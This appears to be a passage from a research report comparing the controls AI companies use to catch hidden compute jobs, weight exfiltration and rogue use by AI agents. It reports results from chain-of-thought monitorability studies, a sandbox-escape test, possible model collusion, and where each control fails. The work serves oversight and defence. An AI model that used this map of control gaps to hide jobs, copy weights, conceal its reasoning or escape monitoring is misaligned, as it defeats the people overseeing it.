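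People can read only a small share of what the monitors flag. If the monitors check 200,000 exchanges in a week and flag 1% of them, that makes 2,000 flags. A second automated stage discards about 95% of the flags, leaving about 100. Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week in April. When the company mixed five records of staged attacks into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four of them. With so few cases, the true share of attacks it passes on could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

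The first stage of monitoring flagged both incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted cluster jobs in bulk, but the second stage did not pass either one on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behavior. It could filter out a small hidden job for the same reason, even if the first stage had flagged it. To find such jobs, a company could send flags about compute to the team that keeps the ledger, which has other records to check them against.

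METR's later assessment was less favorable than these scores suggest. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's August rating of "low" risk as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they write that examples withheld from the public version of the report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

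### Reasoning that is harder to read

Much of the value of agent monitoring comes from reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in the method but warns that it may be fragile, because changes in how companies build models could make the text less informative.

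Some early evidence was reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. This would make it hard for them to deliberately leave out evidence of misconduct.

By November, OpenAI's researchers expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grew more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could weaken monitoring: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

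Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. The study found that models that predicted text more accurately, as measured by lower perplexity, could do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

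These findings are troubling because companies want lower perplexity for ordinary commercial reasons. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that every leading lab should publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports figures from three of the tests:

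- Without writing out any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- When told to escape from the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

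The escape figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The institute tested a prerelease version of the model with its safeguards off. The test measures what the model can do when instructed, not how often it would try to escape during ordinary work.

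A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model needs it to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four open models, including a medical diagnosis task that was too hard for them without written reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced their answers, but they almost never mentioned it. The models were not necessarily hiding anything, which suggests that an agent's log could omit the real reason for an extra job even if the agent did not intend to deceive.

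Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored readable reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The training also made the safety behavior of unaltered models easier to predict on three benchmarks. These results support continued investment in agent monitoring, but a company would have to apply the method to each new model and check that it still worked.

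The findings make compute records more valuable because a job occupies the same accelerators whether or not the agent wrote down its plan. Watching agents' actions does not fully replace reading their reasoning, since the monitor in the escape test looked only at actions. A power meter or a cloud provider's invoice depends on neither the agent's text nor its command log.

If agents' reasoning becomes less readable, the best remaining evidence of a job's purpose would be what people wrote, such as the employee's instructions and the approval for the job. Companies would then have more reason to keep those instructions and link them to the scheduler's records.

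### Comparing the controls

The table below compares how the controls perform against three outcomes. "Inferred" means the verdict is based on how the control works, because nobody has published a test of it against an AI agent attempting that outcome inside an AI company.

| Control | Hidden job | Weight exfiltration | Rogue use through privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with conditional key release | Misses a job that runs on approved software (inferred from design documents) | Prevents use of a stolen encrypted file on unapproved machines, but not the copying (inferred from design documents) | Misses, because the server already has the key (inferred) |
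| Compute accounting | Detects afterward, if the records are intact (inferred) | Misses, because copying needs little accelerator time (inferred) | A chip ledger misses; a ledger of requests could detect (inferred) |
| Telemetry | Detects some forbidden types of work (small experiments); misses unapproved work of a permitted type (inferred) | Could detect a large transfer from network readings (inferred) | Misses, because the extra requests resemble normal service (inferred) |
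| Egress limits | Miss a job that stays inside the network (inferred) | Slow the copying, and prevent a full copy if someone intervenes in time (company reports and published estimates) | Miss, because the requests stay inside the network (inferred) |
| Agent monitoring | Detects some (inferred from Anthropic's tests on other misconduct) | Detects some and may block some (inferred from the same tests) | Detects some if the agent's activity is monitored (inferred) |

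Rogue use through privileged access has the fewest defenses. None of the hardware controls addresses it directly, so a company would depend on agent monitoring, request records and strict permissions. Weight exfiltration has the most defenses because the weight files are large, have to cross a network boundary and, if the company encrypts them, are useless without a key.

Accounting and agent monitoring cover different kinds of hidden jobs. Accounting covers every accelerator, so it includes jobs started by agents that nobody was monitoring. But if an agent filed a job under a valid approval, the ledger would balance, and only someone who compared the job with the agent's task would notice the problem. AEGIS automates part of that comparison by checking an agent's activity against a signed profile.

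### Which to rely on

One argument for agent monitoring is that a company can change it quickly. Anthropic's later monitor flagged 93% of the successful side tasks in one benchmark, up from 70% for the earlier version, and the company made this change without replacing any chips. Some of the hardware in the draft SL5 standard, by contrast, would take years to develop. Agent monitoring is probably also cheaper to start, because the company already has the models and most of the logs, although Anthropic has not published the running costs of its monitoring.

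The strongest advantage of agent monitoring is that it can assess the purpose of an agent's actions. A monitor with access to the agent's task could detect that a training run was unnecessary.

The main argument for hardware records is that they can survive when software on the host does not. Power meters and cloud invoices have this advantage, but most telemetry lacks it because it passes through that software. Hardware records also include agents that the monitoring doesn't cover, like the sub-agents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's sensitive cluster.

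Hardware records can prompt the kind of active investigation that METR, in its pilot, considered effective against large rogue deployments. But this is a slow way to find out what happened, because someone then has to read the agent's log.

### Whether the layers fail independently

Using both kinds of control helps most if they miss different jobs. For an agent monitor and a compute ledger,

P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(ledger misses, given that the monitor missed)

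Suppose the monitor misses 20% of hidden jobs and the ledger misses 30%. If the failures are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hidden jobs get past both. But if the ledger misses 80% of the jobs that the monitor misses, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% get past both. Testing each control separately would not reveal the difference, because each control's overall miss rate is the same in both cases.

Two cases suggest that different layers catch different things. Anthropic trained a model to misbehave in a way that was hard to find. The company's pre-release audit missed the problem, but its monitoring detected the harmful behavior. AISI describes an agent that tried to reach the institute's test infrastructure from an outside service while cheating on a misconfigured test. The attempt set off an ordinary security alert, which did not depend on anyone reading the agent's reasoning. However, neither case involved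 a compute ledger, and so few successes can't establish how often two layers would fail together.

The scheduler's log, the ledger and the agent monitor could also fail in the same way if one model wrote parts of all three. This could easily happen at a company like Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August report, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases. A single misunderstanding, such as treating a certain kind of job as harmless, could end up in all three systems. A misaligned model could introduce the same gap on purpose, though there is no public evidence that one has.

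The people checking this code also rely on models. In April, Anthropic was increasingly using Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. It expected this testing to make escapes harder, provided that the model did not deliberately underperform. Its automated code reviewer and agent monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to cooperate to hide misconduct. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important cases that the monitoring models had missed and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also ran small staged tests in which a model monitored another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But it acknowledges that these scenarios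 were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model did most of the grading. The checks are good evidence against frequent collusion, but weaker evidence against unintentional errors that the models share.

Anthropic says its monitoring relies significantly on agents not knowing its details, but an agent that maintains the monitoring code may have to learn some of them. Egress limits and key services depend less on secrecy because they can still work when an attacker knows the rules.

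Hardware records are more independent of an AI company's agents when another company produces them. The agents don't write NVIDIA's firmware, the cloud provider's billing system or the software in a power meter. But they may well write the program that compares those records with the company's approvals. If that program drops entries, it can miss unauthorized use even when the meters are accurate. The staff who receive the alerts are another shared point of failure, as OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

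A company could keep the comparison program small, have people write and review it, and bar agents from changing it. It could also run the agent monitor on another vendor's model, in line with Martin and Mercer's advice, though that would give a competitor's model access to sensitive logs.

The company could also measure the overlap directly. Its security team could plant various kinds of unapproved jobs on a research cluster, without telling the staff or agents who run the controls, and record which controls detected each job. If the monitor missed 40 of 200 planted jobs, a ledger that failed independently and had a 30% miss rate would miss about 12 of those 40. A count closer to 30 would be strong evidence that the two controls share a weakness. No AI company has published such a test.
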